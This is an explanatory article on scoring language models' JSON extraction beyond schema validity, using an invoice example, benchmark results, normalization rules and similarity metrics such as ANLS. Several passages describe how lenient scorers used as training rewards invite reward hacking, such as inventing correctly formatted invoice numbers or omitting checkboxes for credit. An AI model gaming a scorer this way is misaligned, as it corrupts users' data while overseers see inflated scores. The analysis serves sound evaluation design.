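# Scoring JSON information extraction beyond schema validity

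## The extraction task and why a valid schema is not enough

Information extraction is the task of turning a document written for people, such as an invoice, a court filing or a bank statement, into data that a program can store and use. Clerks used to type the values into a database by hand, but language models now do much of this work. The model receives the document and a list of fields, and returns the fields filled in. The result is usually in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text data format. A JSON object is a set of keys, each with a value. The value can be a string, a number, true or false, a list, another object, or null, which means "no value".

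A JSON Schema, itself written in JSON, lists the wanted fields. For each field it gives a name, a type and usually a description in ordinary language. It can also make a field required, allow null, or restrict the value to a pattern. One schema covers a whole kind of document, so the same invoice schema applies to every supplier, however different the pages look. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) define the task this way in LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench*, a test set of 370 business documents with 67 schemas. LlamaIndex sells extraction software, and its product ranks first on the test.

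A program called a validator takes a schema and a JSON object and returns whether the object conforms to the schema. It checks keys, types and patterns. It ignores the descriptions, the only part of the schema that explains what a value should mean, and it does not use the source document.

### An invoice and its answer key

The following invoice serves as the example from here on.

```
Harbour Supplies Ltd, Bristol, UK
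Invoice INV-20481        Date 03/04/2026

Rope 20 m      2      30.00
Shackle        4      20.00
Rope 20 m      1      15.00

Subtotal              65.00
VAT                   13.00
Total                £78.00
```

The schema has seven single-valued fields and one list, `lines`, in which every record has a description, a quantity and an amount. The answer key, meaning the JSON object that counts as correct for this document, looks like this:

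```json
{
  "invoice_number": "INV-20481",
  "invoice_date": "2026-04-03",
  "due_date": null,
  "seller_name": "Harbour Supplies Ltd",
  "seller_vat_id": null,
  "currency": "GBP",
  "total": 78.00,
  "lines": [
    {"description": "Rope 20 m", "quantity": 2, "amount": 30.00},
    {"description": "Shackle",   "quantity": 4, "amount": 20.00},
    {"description": "Rope 20 m", "quantity": 1, "amount": 15.00}
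  ]
}
```

Most of these values are copied straight from the page, but the date needs interpretation. 03/04/2026 could mean 3 April or 4 March, and only the Bristol address settles it, since British invoices put the day first. The currency code comes from a pound sign. The page gives no due date or VAT registration number, so both fields are null. An invoice that charges VAT would normally print the seller's number, so a model might be prone to inventing one. If we count each single-valued field as one cell and each field inside each line as another, the key has 7 + 9 = 16 cells, of which 14 hold a value.

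Some methods of producing the answer key take much more work than others. For Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, an unrelated benchmark with the same name, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) had people fill in every key by hand, which took about eight hours for each company filing with 369 fields. For most of their real documents, Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex instead ran several extraction systems, accepted the values they all agreed on, and sent the rest to a reviewer. For very long lists, they wrote the data first and generated the document from it, so they already knew every value.

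### A valid object with nothing right in it

Here is another output for the same invoice.

```json
{
  "invoice_number": "INV-20487",
  "invoice_date": "2026-03-04",
  "due_date": "2026-04-03",
  "seller_name": "Harbour Ropes Ltd",
  "seller_vat_id": "GB123456789",
  "currency": "USD",
  "total": 65.00,
  "lines": [
    {"description": "Rope 2 m", "quantity": 20, "amount": 36.00},
    {"description": "Tackle",   "quantity": 5,  "amount": 24.00},
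    {"description": "Rope 2 m", "quantity": 20, "amount": 18.00}
  ]
}
```

The output passes a validator because all the keys are present, the dates are real dates, the amounts are numbers, and the VAT number matches the British format. But all sixteen cells are wrong. For example, the total is actually the subtotal, the quantities of rope come from the "20 m" in the description, the line amounts have VAT added, and the due date was invented by adding thirty days to a misread invoice date.

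Real models make several of these mistakes. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) present ReceiptBench, a set of 10,656 real receipts, tickets and hotel bills from Zhejiang University, with 19 fields to extract from each. They found that models confused 1 with 7 in invoice numbers, swapped day and month in dates such as 02/03/24, and made up a plausible invoice number when the receipt had none.

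### Four kinds of error

Ferguson and colleagues distinguish four kinds of extraction error. A structural error is broken JSON or the wrong nesting, such as a `lines` field that holds one long string instead of a list. An omission leaves out a value that the document contains, such as the second purchase of rope, which a careless reader might take for a duplicate. A hallucination adds a value that the document does not support, such as the VAT number above. An inaccuracy is a wrong value for something the document does give, such as 65.00 for the total. A validator can catch structural errors, but it can't catch inaccuracies or hallucinations if the values have the right type. It catches an omission only if the schema forbids the gap, and a general invoice schema can't specify that this invoice has three lines.

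The definitions don't cleanly separate hallucination from inaccuracy. "USD" appears nowhere on the invoice, so in one sense the model made it up. A scorer (the program that compares an output with the answer key, the document or both, and returns a number) can't detect this from the key alone. With only the key, it can only count a value as a hallucination if the key has null, and as an inaccuracy if the key has a different value. Ferguson and colleagues use this rule for hallucinations.

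Hallucinations and omissions are worth distinguishing because a hallucination puts false data into a system, while an omission loses true data and often leaves a visible gap. Models also tend to make different errors. On ReceiptBench, Wang and colleagues counted 516 hallucinations by Google's Gemini-3-Pro and 248 by a small open model that they had trained on receipts. The small model's most common error was omission, with 849 cases.

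### Precision, recall and F1

To turn such errors into a score, most scorers count cells. Precision is the share of the cells in the output that are correct. Recall is the share of the cells in the answer key that the output gets right. With C correct cells, M cells in the output and G cells in the key, precision is C/M and recall is C/G. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of the two is low, and it simplifies to

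F1 = 2C / (M + G).

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *ExtractBench Pro*, LlamaIndex's harder successor to its first benchmark, and take the mean over documents.

Suppose a model drops the last line of the Harbour invoice but gets everything else right. Then C = 13, M = 13 and G = 16, so precision is 100%, recall is 13/16, or 81%, and F1 is 26/29, or about 90%. If it returns all three lines correctly but invents a fourth, C = 16 and M = 19, so recall is 100%, precision falls to 84%, and F1 is 91%. If its only error is misreading the total, all three measures are 15/16, or 94%. This method counts a correct null as a correct cell, which not every scorer does. It also gives every cell the same weight, so a wrong total counts no more than a wrong quantity of shackles. The total would matter more to someone paying the invoice, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report the share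 of documents with no errors.

### When the scorer itself is wrong

A scorer can make two kinds of error. A false reject is a correct value that the scorer marks wrong. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) require an exact match in *The Structured Output Benchmark* and acknowledge that their scorer therefore marks "USA" wrong when the answer key has "United States". A false accept is a wrong value that the scorer marks correct, as when a scorer that tolerates small typos accepts INV-20487 when the key has INV-20481. Scoring by schema validity alone is the extreme case, because it accepts every wrong value of the right type.

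For a one-off measurement, the two are about equally annoying, since one makes the model look worse than it is and the other makes it look better. They are no longer equally bad when the score is used as a training signal.

In reinforcement learning, the model, now called the policy, produces an output and receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts its weights slightly to make high-reward outputs more likely. For extraction, a scoring program can supply the reward directly. Wang and colleagues train this way, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the program scores each one, and the update favours answers that score above the group's average. Because only differences within a group matter, validity alone is nearly useless as a reward for a capable model. If all eight answers to the invoice prompt are valid, they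 earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them, whether they give the total as 78.00 or 65.00.

Suppose a scorer checks only the format of invoice numbers, "INV-" followed by five digits. As a test, it overstates accuracy by the rate at which the model misreads numbers, which may be a few percent. Using the same scorer as a reward changes that rate, because on a blurred scan a null gets no credit, while an invented number in the right format always gets full credit, even if the model hasn't read the scan. Training therefore pushes the model towards inventing numbers, and in the worst case every number is wrong while the score stays perfect.

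A false reject usually does less harm than a false accept. If the scorer accepts "Harbour Supplies Ltd" and rejects "Harbour Supplies Limited", the policy can learn to write "Ltd", which is also right. False rejects still slow training, and if the scorer rejects every right answer in a group, the policy learns nothing useful from that group. A mistake in the answer key is worse because the scorer rejects the right value and also rewards the wrong one, and the policy learns the wrong value from that false accept.

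### How far validity and accuracy come apart

Contextual AI's ExtractBench, published in February 2026, has 35 PDF documents of five kinds, with 12,867 values in the answer keys. Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on it. On sports results, 27 of 30 outputs were valid (90%), but only 45 of 360 fields passed (12.5%).

That second number counts each schema field once per document and model, rather than each value, so it doesn't mean that 87.5% of the values were wrong. Ferguson and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to their list scoring, which marks down nested athlete records for structural discrepancies even where most of the individual values are right. The credit agreements give a fairer idea of the gap. Their schema has only 13 fields. The two Claude models could not open the files, which exceeded a page limit, but the other four models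 produced valid JSON every time, and 439 of their 520 fields (84%) passed.

The benchmark's headline figure, an overall pass rate of 4.6%, mostly reflects the company filings with 369 fields. These filings account for 84% of all field evaluations, and no model produced a valid output for any of them. Ferguson and colleagues also report an accuracy of 72.9% within valid outputs. But they count 844 passes over the 1,874 fields in the 107 valid outputs, which is 45%, so the two accuracy figures must have been calculated differently.

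The Structured Output Benchmark (Singh et al., April 2026) reports validity and exact value accuracy side by side for 21 models. The material comes from Wikipedia passages, scanned or printed pages, and recorded meetings. The models receive all of it as text, so the scores exclude their errors in processing images or audio. The table shows the most accurate model for each source. The last column is a score that gives partial credit for shared words.

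| Source | Records | Best model | Valid outputs | Exact values | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Image | 209 | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% |
| Audio | 115 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 46.4% |

Part of the gap comes from the scorer's strictness. The exact-value score gives zero to a correct answer worded differently or a correct list in a different order. The word-overlap column suggests that this explains a fair amount of the gap on images, but the audio results are still poor by that measure. Speakers in one recorded meeting gave a product's target age as 15 to 35 years, and a model returned "25 to 35", which is typical of the errors a validator misses.

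Forcing the output to be valid does little to make its values correct. Most providers offer constrained decoding, which blocks any continuation that would break the schema at each step of generation. Singh and colleagues tried it with three models on the audio records, and value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. In Contextual AI's ExtractBench, the providers' systems rejected some schemas outright, and valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small language models, gives the clearest example. Asking for JSON in the prompt produced 70.0% valid outputs and 31.5% correct answers. Enforcing a schema with room only for the answer raised validity to 99.0% but lowered correct answers to 26.8%, so about 72% of all outputs were valid but wrong. The paper proposes reporting this share separately, as the wrong-valid-schema rate. When the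 constraint was applied later, accuracy rose to 40.7% and every output was valid, so the loss of accuracy depends on how the constraint works.

### Newer results, and who produced them

These figures are already dated, since the models in Contextual AI's test are from 2025. Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, a later and longer ranking on the same records, shows a slightly higher best text accuracy of 84.5% and no change for image and audio. Dedicated extraction systems and coding agents, which can reread a document and write programs to process it, have improved much more. In July 2026 the best system on LlamaIndex's ExtractBench reached an F1 of 95.6%. By November, according to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, many systems scored above 95% on most of the existing benchmarks.

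LlamaIndex's ExtractBench Pro consists of 100 generated documents, made difficult on purpose. OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-6 Astra has the highest F1, 96.3%, but got only 59 documents entirely right. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5.5 got 61 right, the most of any system, with an F1 of 93.1%. The gap between F1 and the share of documents extracted without error is even wider on the 22 documents that depend on special reading rules. LlamaIndex's best system has an F1 of 99.7% on these but gets only 36% of them entirely right. They average about 5,500 values each, so even a tiny error rate puts at least one mistake in most of them.

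Errors also come in clusters. One of the documents contains a report of an investment fund's holdings, followed by amendments. According to a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces the earlier tables in full. A system that misses the note gives 181,170 for one holding instead of the correct 164,865, and can get 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong in the same way, all with values that would pass a validator.

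Most of the organisations behind these benchmarks have a stake in the results.

| Benchmark | Maker | Date | How the maker's own system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual AI's ExtractBench | Contextual AI, a company | February 2026 | None entered |
| Structured Output Benchmark | JigsawStack, a company | April 2026 | 6th of 21 overall |
| ReceiptBench | Zhejiang University | May 2026 | First, after training on ReceiptBench data |
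| LlamaIndex's ExtractBench | LlamaIndex, a company | July 2026 | First of 14 |
| ExtractBench Pro | LlamaIndex, a company | November 2026 | Third of 18 |

A benchmark's maker chooses the documents, schemas and scoring rules, and any of these can unintentionally favour a system built by the same people. The ranking of the top systems is therefore weaker evidence than the general level of their scores. On LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, the company's own product leads OpenAI's Codex agent by 95.6% to 93.6%, a margin that different documents might well reverse. The choice of test is less likely to explain why two quite different systems both score above 90%.

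## Normalizing dates, numbers and strings before comparison

A scorer that compared values character by character would mark "3 April 2026" wrong when the answer key has "2026-04-03". Most scorers therefore normalize both values, rewriting them in a common form, before checking whether they are equal. An output value p matches a key value g when n(p) = n(g), where n is the normalizing function. This is called exact match after normalization, and it gives a yes-or-no result, while a similarity score gives a degree of agreement, usually between 0 and 1.

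In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,777 US government forms that a program had filled in with invented data. One form has the customer number DPM-2020-16514. From a low-resolution copy, Llama 4 Maverick returned "DPM 2020-16514" and Qwen3-VL 8B returned "DPM-2020-18514". Each answer has one wrong character out of 14, so edit similarity, which counts single-character edits, gives both a score of 13/14, or 0.93. But Maverick only replaced a hyphen with a space, while Qwen changed a digit, which makes it a different customer number. An exact comparison rejects both answers, but a scorer that first turns hyphens into spaces accepts Maverick's and still rejects Qwen's.

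Barzelay and colleagues use exact match after normalization as their main metric and also report average edit similarity. The similarity score is 2.4 percentage points higher on average, which they take to mean that most errors are complete misses. For Google's small Gemma 3 4B the gap is 9.7 points (75.0% against 65.3%), which they attribute to formatting. But edit similarity also gives partial credit when a digit is wrong, so the gap could include misreadings as well as formatting errors. Its size also depends on which formatting differences were already removed by normalization, and the paper doesn't list those steps.

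Adding a normalization step after the others can make more values equal, but never fewer. Lowercasing makes "GBP" equal to "gbp", which prevents a false reject. It also makes "MW" equal to "mW", although a megawatt is a billion milliwatts. The same rule can therefore be safe in a currency field and produce false accepts in a unit field.

### The rules of LlamaIndex's ExtractBench

Zhang and colleagues list their matching rules in order, and the first one that applies to a value decides.

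1. The scorer rewrites any string in one of eight common date formats, such as "3/28/2019" or "March 28, 2019", to the ISO form 2019-03-28. It does this to the output and the key alike.
2. Two free-text fields get an edit-similarity comparison, copied from the scorer of another benchmark, Extend's LongArray, so that results on long lists are comparable.
3. In all other strings, the scorer collapses runs of whitespace into one space and trims the ends. The strings must then be identical, including upper and lower case. It doesn't strip punctuation, unify Unicode variants or interpret currency signs and thousands separators.
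4. Everything else must be plainly equal. Numbers have no tolerance, and the string "1,000" never equals the number 1000.

The date rule applies to strings in every field, so it needs guards against strings that only look like dates. The scorer leaves a string unchanged if it is shorter than 4 or longer than 50 characters, contains only digits, contains ten or more digits in a row, or gives a year outside 1900 to 2100. An account number such as 20260403 is therefore left unchanged, but a model that writes the invoice date as 20260403 is marked wrong. An order number such as 3-4-2026 would still become a date, but this does no harm unless a model returns it as 3/4/2026.

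Scanned forms get some exceptions because the printed template can make strict scoring unfair. The answer key lists these exceptions for particular fields before any scoring, and they apply equally to every system. The scorer tries them only after an exact match fails, so they can never turn a pass into a failure. The last column of the table below gives a wrong answer that each exception could let through.

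| Leniency | What it accepts | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| `null_equals_false` | Null or false for a blank checkbox | Null from a model that skipped the box |
| `case_insensitive` | "HARBOUR" for "Harbour" | "mW" for "MW" |
| `optional_terminal_punctuation` | One extra or missing . , ; or : at the end | Very little |
| `punctuation_spacing` | "Bristol,UK" for "Bristol, UK" | "1,5" (one and a half) for "1, 5" (two numbers) |
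| `phone_digits` | Phone numbers with the same last ten digits | A number in Maine for one in London |
| `lenient_date` | Years that the form splits in two, and two-digit years in either century | 1926 where "26" means 2026 |

The phone rule can treat a London number as a Maine number, because many London numbers start with 20 7 after the country code and Maine's area code is 207. This hardly matters for the American forms in the benchmark, but it might in a schema for international suppliers.

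### A metric for each field

Ferguson and colleagues argue that no single rule suits a whole schema. Exact match marks harmless variations in names as errors, while fuzzy comparison treats critical identifiers like descriptive text. In Contextual AI's ExtractBench, each schema field therefore has an annotation that specifies its metric. The presets include exact match for identifiers and counts, case-insensitive match for status values, and a tolerance of 0.1% for amounts. For free text, a language model judges whether two values mean the same thing. Someone who knows the documents can edit the annotations without changing the scorer's code.

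ReceiptBench also varies the metric by field. Wang and colleagues lowercase and trim text before checking for an exact match, and if a name or place doesn't match, they pass it to a language model. They accept amounts that differ by up to one millionth. This tolerance covers only the small errors that arise because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly (0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004), so a difference of one penny still counts as wrong.

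The table shows the three schemes applied to possible outputs for the Harbour invoice. For Contextual AI, the assumed schema specifies exact match for the date and invoice number, the 0.1% tolerance for the total, and a language-model judge for the seller.

| Output | Answer key | LlamaIndex | ReceiptBench | Contextual AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2026 | 2026-04-03 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
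| inv-20481 | INV-20481 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 77.99 | 78.00 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Harbour Supplies Limited | Harbour Supplies Ltd | Wrong | Model decides | Model decides |

The three schemes don't fully agree on any of these rows, so a 90% score can mean quite different things under different schemes.

Metrics declared field by field fit the documents best, but they are easy to get wrong. A schema with 369 fields needs 369 choices, and a bad choice may go unnoticed. If the schema stores the invoice number as the integer 20481 and someone gives it the 0.1% tolerance meant for amounts, the scorer accepts anything within 20 of the right number, including the misreading 20487. With the same tolerance, a year stored as the number 2026 matches every year from 2024 to 2028. LlamaIndex's approach of strict rules with a short list of exceptions is cruder, but it leaves fewer places where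 such a mistake could go unnoticed.

### Dates that two countries read differently

The slash dates in Zhang and colleagues' examples all put the month first, as Americans do. A scorer that parses the Harbour invoice's 03/04/2026 this way gets 4 March instead of 3 April. It then marks a model wrong for copying "03/04/2026" from the page, and accepts "04/03/2026", which isn't on the page.

The problem is worse if the answer key stores the date as printed, because the scorer then converts the key itself to 4 March, rejects the correct 2026-04-03 and accepts 2026-03-04. Accepting both orders doesn't solve the problem either, because the scorer would then miss the day-and-month swap that Wang and colleagues found models making.

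A quick test can miss such a fault because many dates, such as 28/03/2026, have only one possible reading, and a parser that tries month-first and then falls back to day-first will get them right. But for 132 of the 365 days in a year (36%), both orders give a real date and the two dates differ.

ReceiptBench's scorer avoids the problem of ambiguous dates by not parsing dates at all. Annotators resolve ambiguous dates using the convention of the country on the receipt, and the model must return dates as YYYY-MM-DD, which the scorer compares as text. This seems better than having the scorer interpret dates, because the model can see where the receipt is from, such as a Bristol address, while a scorer working only from the answer key can't.

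### Amounts, percentages and units

In JSON, 78 and 78.00 are the same number, so a model can write the total either way. In a string field, "78" and "78.00" are different unless the scorer converts both to numbers. To convert "£78.00", the scorer must first remove the currency symbol, which also makes it equal to "$78.00". That's acceptable here because the schema asks for the currency in a separate field. Without that field, the scorer would miss a wrong currency.

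Separators are harder to normalize because they vary by country. A German supplier might write one thousand euros as 1.000,00, while a British one would write 1,000.00. A common parsing method deletes the commas and converts the rest to a number, which turns 1.000,00 into 1. If the scorer does this to the answer key, a model that returns "1.00" passes with an amount a thousand times too small. "1.000" could mean either one or one thousand, so, as with dates, the scorer would need information about where the document came from.

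VAT on the Harbour invoice is 13.00 on 65.00. If the schema had a field for the rate, a model could reasonably return "20%", 20 or 0.2. A scorer could treat all three as equal, but then it would also accept 0.2% when the correct rate is 20%. A safer approach is for the field's description to ask for "the rate in percent, as a number" and for the scorer to accept only 20.

Confusing units can also make a value wrong by a power of ten. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (Fang, Lü and colleagues, 2026) uses models to extract the thicknesses of a laser's thin layers from research papers. In one case the correct widths began 3.8 and 13.0, but the output had 0.38 and 1.3, probably because the model confused nanometres with ångströms, which differ by a factor of ten. The paper's scoring requires numbers to match exactly, so these count as errors. A scorer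 that accepted any value that matches after a unit conversion would have missed them. If a schema has to allow several units, it can put the number and the unit in separate fields, so that the scorer can convert the output and the correct answer to the same unit before comparing them.

### Identifiers, names and characters

An identifier may consist of digits without being a number. ReceiptBench's prompt includes the example invoice number 0306202450122, which loses its leading zero if a program reads it as a number. A scorer that does this would also treat 00781 and 781 as equal, though they might be two different accounts. Long identifiers can also be confused, because a program that stores every number as a 64-bit floating-point value can't distinguish 12345678901234567 from 12345678901234568. A schema can prevent both problems by giving identifiers the type string, as long as the scorer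 doesn't convert them to numbers.

Stripping punctuation from identifiers can make different invoices match. It helps with INV-20481 and INV20481, which are surely the same invoice, but some suppliers number their invoices by date, and without the hyphens 2026-1-12 and 2026-11-2 both become 2026112. If the supplier always uses the same layout, a pattern in the schema is a better way to enforce that layout.

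For company names, a scorer could expand "Ltd" to "Limited" from a fixed list. Deleting such endings altogether would make Harbour Supplies Ltd match Harbour Supplies LLP, though they would be separate legal entities, possibly with separate bank accounts. No list covers every variant. The alternatives are to record several accepted readings in the answer key or to ask a language model whether two names match.

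Strings that look alike can be encoded differently. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, can represent "é" as one character or as "e" followed by an accent. It also has several kinds of hyphen and space. LlamaIndex's scorer doesn't unify these, so it marks an invoice number wrong if the hyphen was copied faithfully from a PDF but is a different kind from the one in the expected answer. Unicode defines standard conversions that reduce these differences. NFC only joins letters with their accents, while NFKC also replaces many characters with plainer equivalents and turns 10³ into 103.

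Good normalization rules often come from knowledge of the subject. Fang and colleagues treat In₀.₄₅Al₀.₅₅As and Al₀.₅₅In₀.₄₅As as equal because both formulas contain the same elements in the same proportions. Sorting the elements before comparison prevents false rejects of this kind and can't make two different materials count as equal.

### Asking for the raw text and the standard form

When a model returns 2026-03-04 for the Harbour date, the answer alone doesn't show whether it misread the page or misunderstood the date. ReceiptBench separates the two by asking for some facts twice. Five of the facts it asks for, namely the start, end and invoice dates, the total and the currency, each have one field for what the page shows and another for the standard form. For the invoice date, the possible results look like this:

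| Raw field | Standard field | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| 03/04/2026 | 2026-04-03 | None |
| 03/04/2026 | 2026-03-04 | Conversion |
| 08/04/2026 | 2026-04-08 | Reading |
| 08/04/2026 | 2026-04-03 | Only the copy of the raw text is wrong |

This works only if the scorer checks the raw field strictly, and ReceiptBench's scorer is not fully strict. It sends raw dates that fail the exact match to the language-model judge, which is instructed to ignore formatting differences and minor typos. The judge might accept "3 April 2026" as the raw text even though that text doesn't appear on the page. The scorer compares the raw total as a number, so the total can also match without keeping its original formatting.

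The published averages don't isolate conversion errors. Gemini-3-Pro has an F1 of 0.91 on the group of standardized dates and totals but only 0.74 on the group that contains their raw versions. The model is unlikely to convert text better than it reads it, so the raw group probably scores lower because it also includes other fields, among them the invoice number, which caused the most errors. To find where a mistake arose, one has to compare the raw and standardized versions of the same value on the same receipt.

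### How a lenient rule becomes a loophole

For amounts, Wang and colleagues treat zero and an empty string as equal, to allow for different ways of writing a missing value, but an amount of zero is not the same as a missing amount. One hotel bill in ReceiptBench shows a balance due of $0.00 because the guest has already paid, and the correct total is 79.33. The base model returned 0.00, which the scorer rightly rejects. If another bill had no total at all, the same 0.00 would be marked correct. A policy trained with this rule would get the same reward for zero as for a blank in that case, so the reward would not teach it the difference. A payment system that receives the zero may record that nothing is owed.

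The checkbox leniency in LlamaIndex's ExtractBench has a similar weakness, because the scorer treats a missing key as null. Where the leniency applies, a policy could omit every checkbox and still get credit for the unmarked ones. A strict rule would also give credit for answering "false" for every unmarked box, but not for omitting the boxes.

A relative tolerance removes the incentive to read large amounts carefully. For a loan of $5,003,417,250, a tolerance of 0.1% allows an error of about $5 million, so a model that returns 5,000,000,000 gets full credit. During training, the policy would get no extra reward for reading the later digits. Below £10, the same tolerance rejects an error of a single penny. A tolerance makes sense where documents contain rounded figures, as financial reports often do. For a price printed to the penny, a fixed tolerance far below a penny is enough.

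### Strict rules and the case against them

Zhang and colleagues use a strict scorer with no language model, so the same output always gets the same score and anyone can check by hand why a value failed. Strictness is a considerable advantage in training, because a scorer that treats fewer differing values as equal leaves fewer false accepts for a policy to exploit.

Strict rules can reject right answers. Some form boxes in VAREX are too small for their text, so "Department" is cut off after "Departmen". The answer key uses the shortened version because that is what a reader can see, and exact match marks a model wrong if it sensibly completes the word. Strict rules can also reward the wrong skill in training. If half of a policy's answers give the total as "£78.00" and half as "78.00", and the scorer accepts only one of these, the update teaches formatting and raises the score without making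 the model better at reading invoices.

Strict comparison is fairer when the schema states the format. LlamaIndex's field descriptions include format requirements, and ReceiptBench's prompt specifies dates as YYYY-MM-DD and totals with two decimals. A value in another format then fails to follow instructions, which the user presumably also wants the model to learn to do. For a reward, strict rules with stated formats seem the better starting point, with exceptions for fields such as company names, where no description can settle every variant. Scoring the same outputs under both strict and lenient rules also helps. If the strict score rises during training while the lenient one stays flat, the model has probably improved only its formatting.

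## String similarity scores and near misses

A similarity score gives partial credit to a value that differs from the answer key, on the assumption that a small difference is a small mistake. This works well for a long product description with one misspelled word, but not for an invoice number, where one wrong character refers to a different invoice.

### Four ways to measure similarity

Edit similarity compares characters. Let LD(p, g) be the Levenshtein distance between an output value p and a key value g, meaning the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. With lengths |p| and |g| in characters,

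edit similarity = 1 − LD(p, g) / max(|p|, |g|).

String similarity scores suit misread characters. *Where is this coming from?* (Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of optical character recognition (OCR) software that reads "apple" as "app1e", with the digit one in place of the letter l. One of the five characters is wrong, so the score is 0.80.

Token F1 compares words. If the two values share C words, and the lengths are now in words,

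token F1 = 2C / (|p| + |g|).

Scorers usually convert both values to lower case and remove punctuation and articles before comparing them, as *Executable Schema Contracts* (2026) does. Word order doesn't affect the score, so "Smith, John" gets full marks for "John Smith", but "12 boxes of 10" also gets full marks for "10 boxes of 12". Removing punctuation is also risky for amounts, because it turns 78.00 into 7800.

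The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that appears in both values in the same order, with gaps allowed. If it has L words, the usual score is 2L / (|p| + |g|). This tolerates extra words but not reordering. For the two box descriptions, the longest common subsequence is "boxes of", so they score 0.5. *AgenticIE* (2025) uses a version of this measure, ROUGE-L, among other scores for values extracted from regulatory documents.

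Embedding similarity is meant for paraphrases, such as "payable within 30 days" and "due in one month". A neural network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Misread characters can distort the score, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues warn that "apple" and "app1e" might score as very different words.

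### ANLS, from street signs to JSON

*Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity (ANLS), now the best-known edit-similarity score for documents. The paper tested models on questions about text in photographs, such as words on signs, labels and buses, and used ANLS to give partial credit when a system found the right text but misread part of it. For each question, ANLS takes the edit similarity to the closest accepted answer and replaces it with zero if it is 0.5 or lower. It then averages these scores over all questions. In one example, the question asked which car maker sponsored an event, the answer was "kia", and a text-recognition system returned "kin". One of the three letters is wrong, so the answer scores 0 under exact match and 0.67 under ANLS.

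The cut-off is there because an answer with more than half its characters wrong probably comes from a different piece of text. *ICDAR 2019 Competition on Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019), a contest in the same task, gives the same reason. This reasoning suits street scenes, where the few pieces of text rarely look alike, better than invoices, which are full of similar dates and amounts. The Harbour subtotal, 65.00, has an edit similarity of 0.60 to the total, 78.00, so a model that returns the subtotal as the total still gets more than half marks.

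Later benchmarks applied ANLS to scanned business documents. Tito and colleagues extended it to lists, and *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023) extended it to questions that the document doesn't answer. Peer, Schöpf and colleagues (2025), in *ANLS**, then added dictionaries, so the new score, ANLS*, can compare whole JSON objects, including lists of records. For a single string, the formula is unchanged except that a similarity of exactly 0.5 now counts. ANLS* also compares numbers as strings, so 0.199999999 scores zero against 0.2.

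ANLS* is still in use. *From Pixels to Structure* (Basu Bir, Christlein and colleagues, 2026) applies it with the 0.5 cut-off to JSON extracted from the records of three university collections.

### Near misses on the invoice

The table shows edit similarity and token F1 for some possible outputs. Every row uses the Harbour invoice, with amounts written as strings, except the last, which is an example from Peer and colleagues.

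| Output | Answer key | Edit similarity | Token F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INV-20487 | INV-20481 | 0.89 | 0 | No |
| 2026-03-04 | 2026-04-03 | 0.80 | 0 | No |
| 18.00 | 78.00 | 0.80 | 0 | No |
| Harbour Ropes Ltd | Harbour Supplies Ltd | 0.75 | 0.67 | No |
| Harbour Supplies Limited | Harbour Supplies Ltd | 0.83 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 31.Dec 2023 | 31.12.2023 | 0.58 | 0 | Yes |

The invoice number has one wrong character out of nine, the date two out of ten, and the total one out of five. All three would pass a threshold of 0.8, while the correct date in the last row would fail. (Its published score of 0.58 fits the formula if there is a space after the dot; without the space, the formula gives 0.64.) Token F1 rejects the three near misses only because each is a single word, and on single words it works like exact match. It gives the wrong company the same score as the right one.

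Much of the credit comes from characters that the model could hardly get wrong. Any date in 2026 shares at least "2026-" and the second hyphen with the correct date, so it scores at least 0.60.

The output in the first section, which gets all sixteen cells of this invoice wrong, still scores 0.53 under ANLS* when amounts are two-decimal strings and the lines are compared in order. The invented due date and VAT number and the wrong currency each score 0. The invoice number scores 0.89, the date 0.80, the seller 0.75 and the total 0.60, and the three lines add 5.39, for a sum of 8.43 out of 16.

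Edit similarity can score a wrong place name above a correct one. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) describes extracting facts from military press releases about Afghanistan, which spell one province both "paktia" and "paktya". These two spellings have an edit similarity of 0.83. Paktika is a different province, but "paktika" has an edit similarity of 0.86 to "paktia". If the reference answer is "paktia", no threshold can accept "paktya" while rejecting "paktika".

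Edit similarity counts how many characters differ, but how serious an error is depends on which ones differ. Embedding similarity has a similar fault. It measures whether two texts are about the same kind of thing, so the name of one boat supplies seller can score high even if a different one sent the invoice.

### Cut-offs and cliffs

A cut-off makes the score drop to zero at an arbitrary point. In the documentation of an ANLS package on PyPI, the correct answer is "Coca Cola". "CocaCola" scores 0.89, while "Cola" has a similarity of 0.44, which the cut-off turns into zero. For any nine-character value, four wrong characters give a score of 0.56 and five give zero.

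Some scorers convert the similarity into a pass or a fail instead. Ferguson and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 for fields that a schema marks for fuzzy matching. Such a rule allows more errors in longer strings. At 0.8, a four-character amount such as 8.00 must match exactly, while 78.00 can have one wrong digit. A British IBAN (international bank account number) has 22 characters and can have four wrong.

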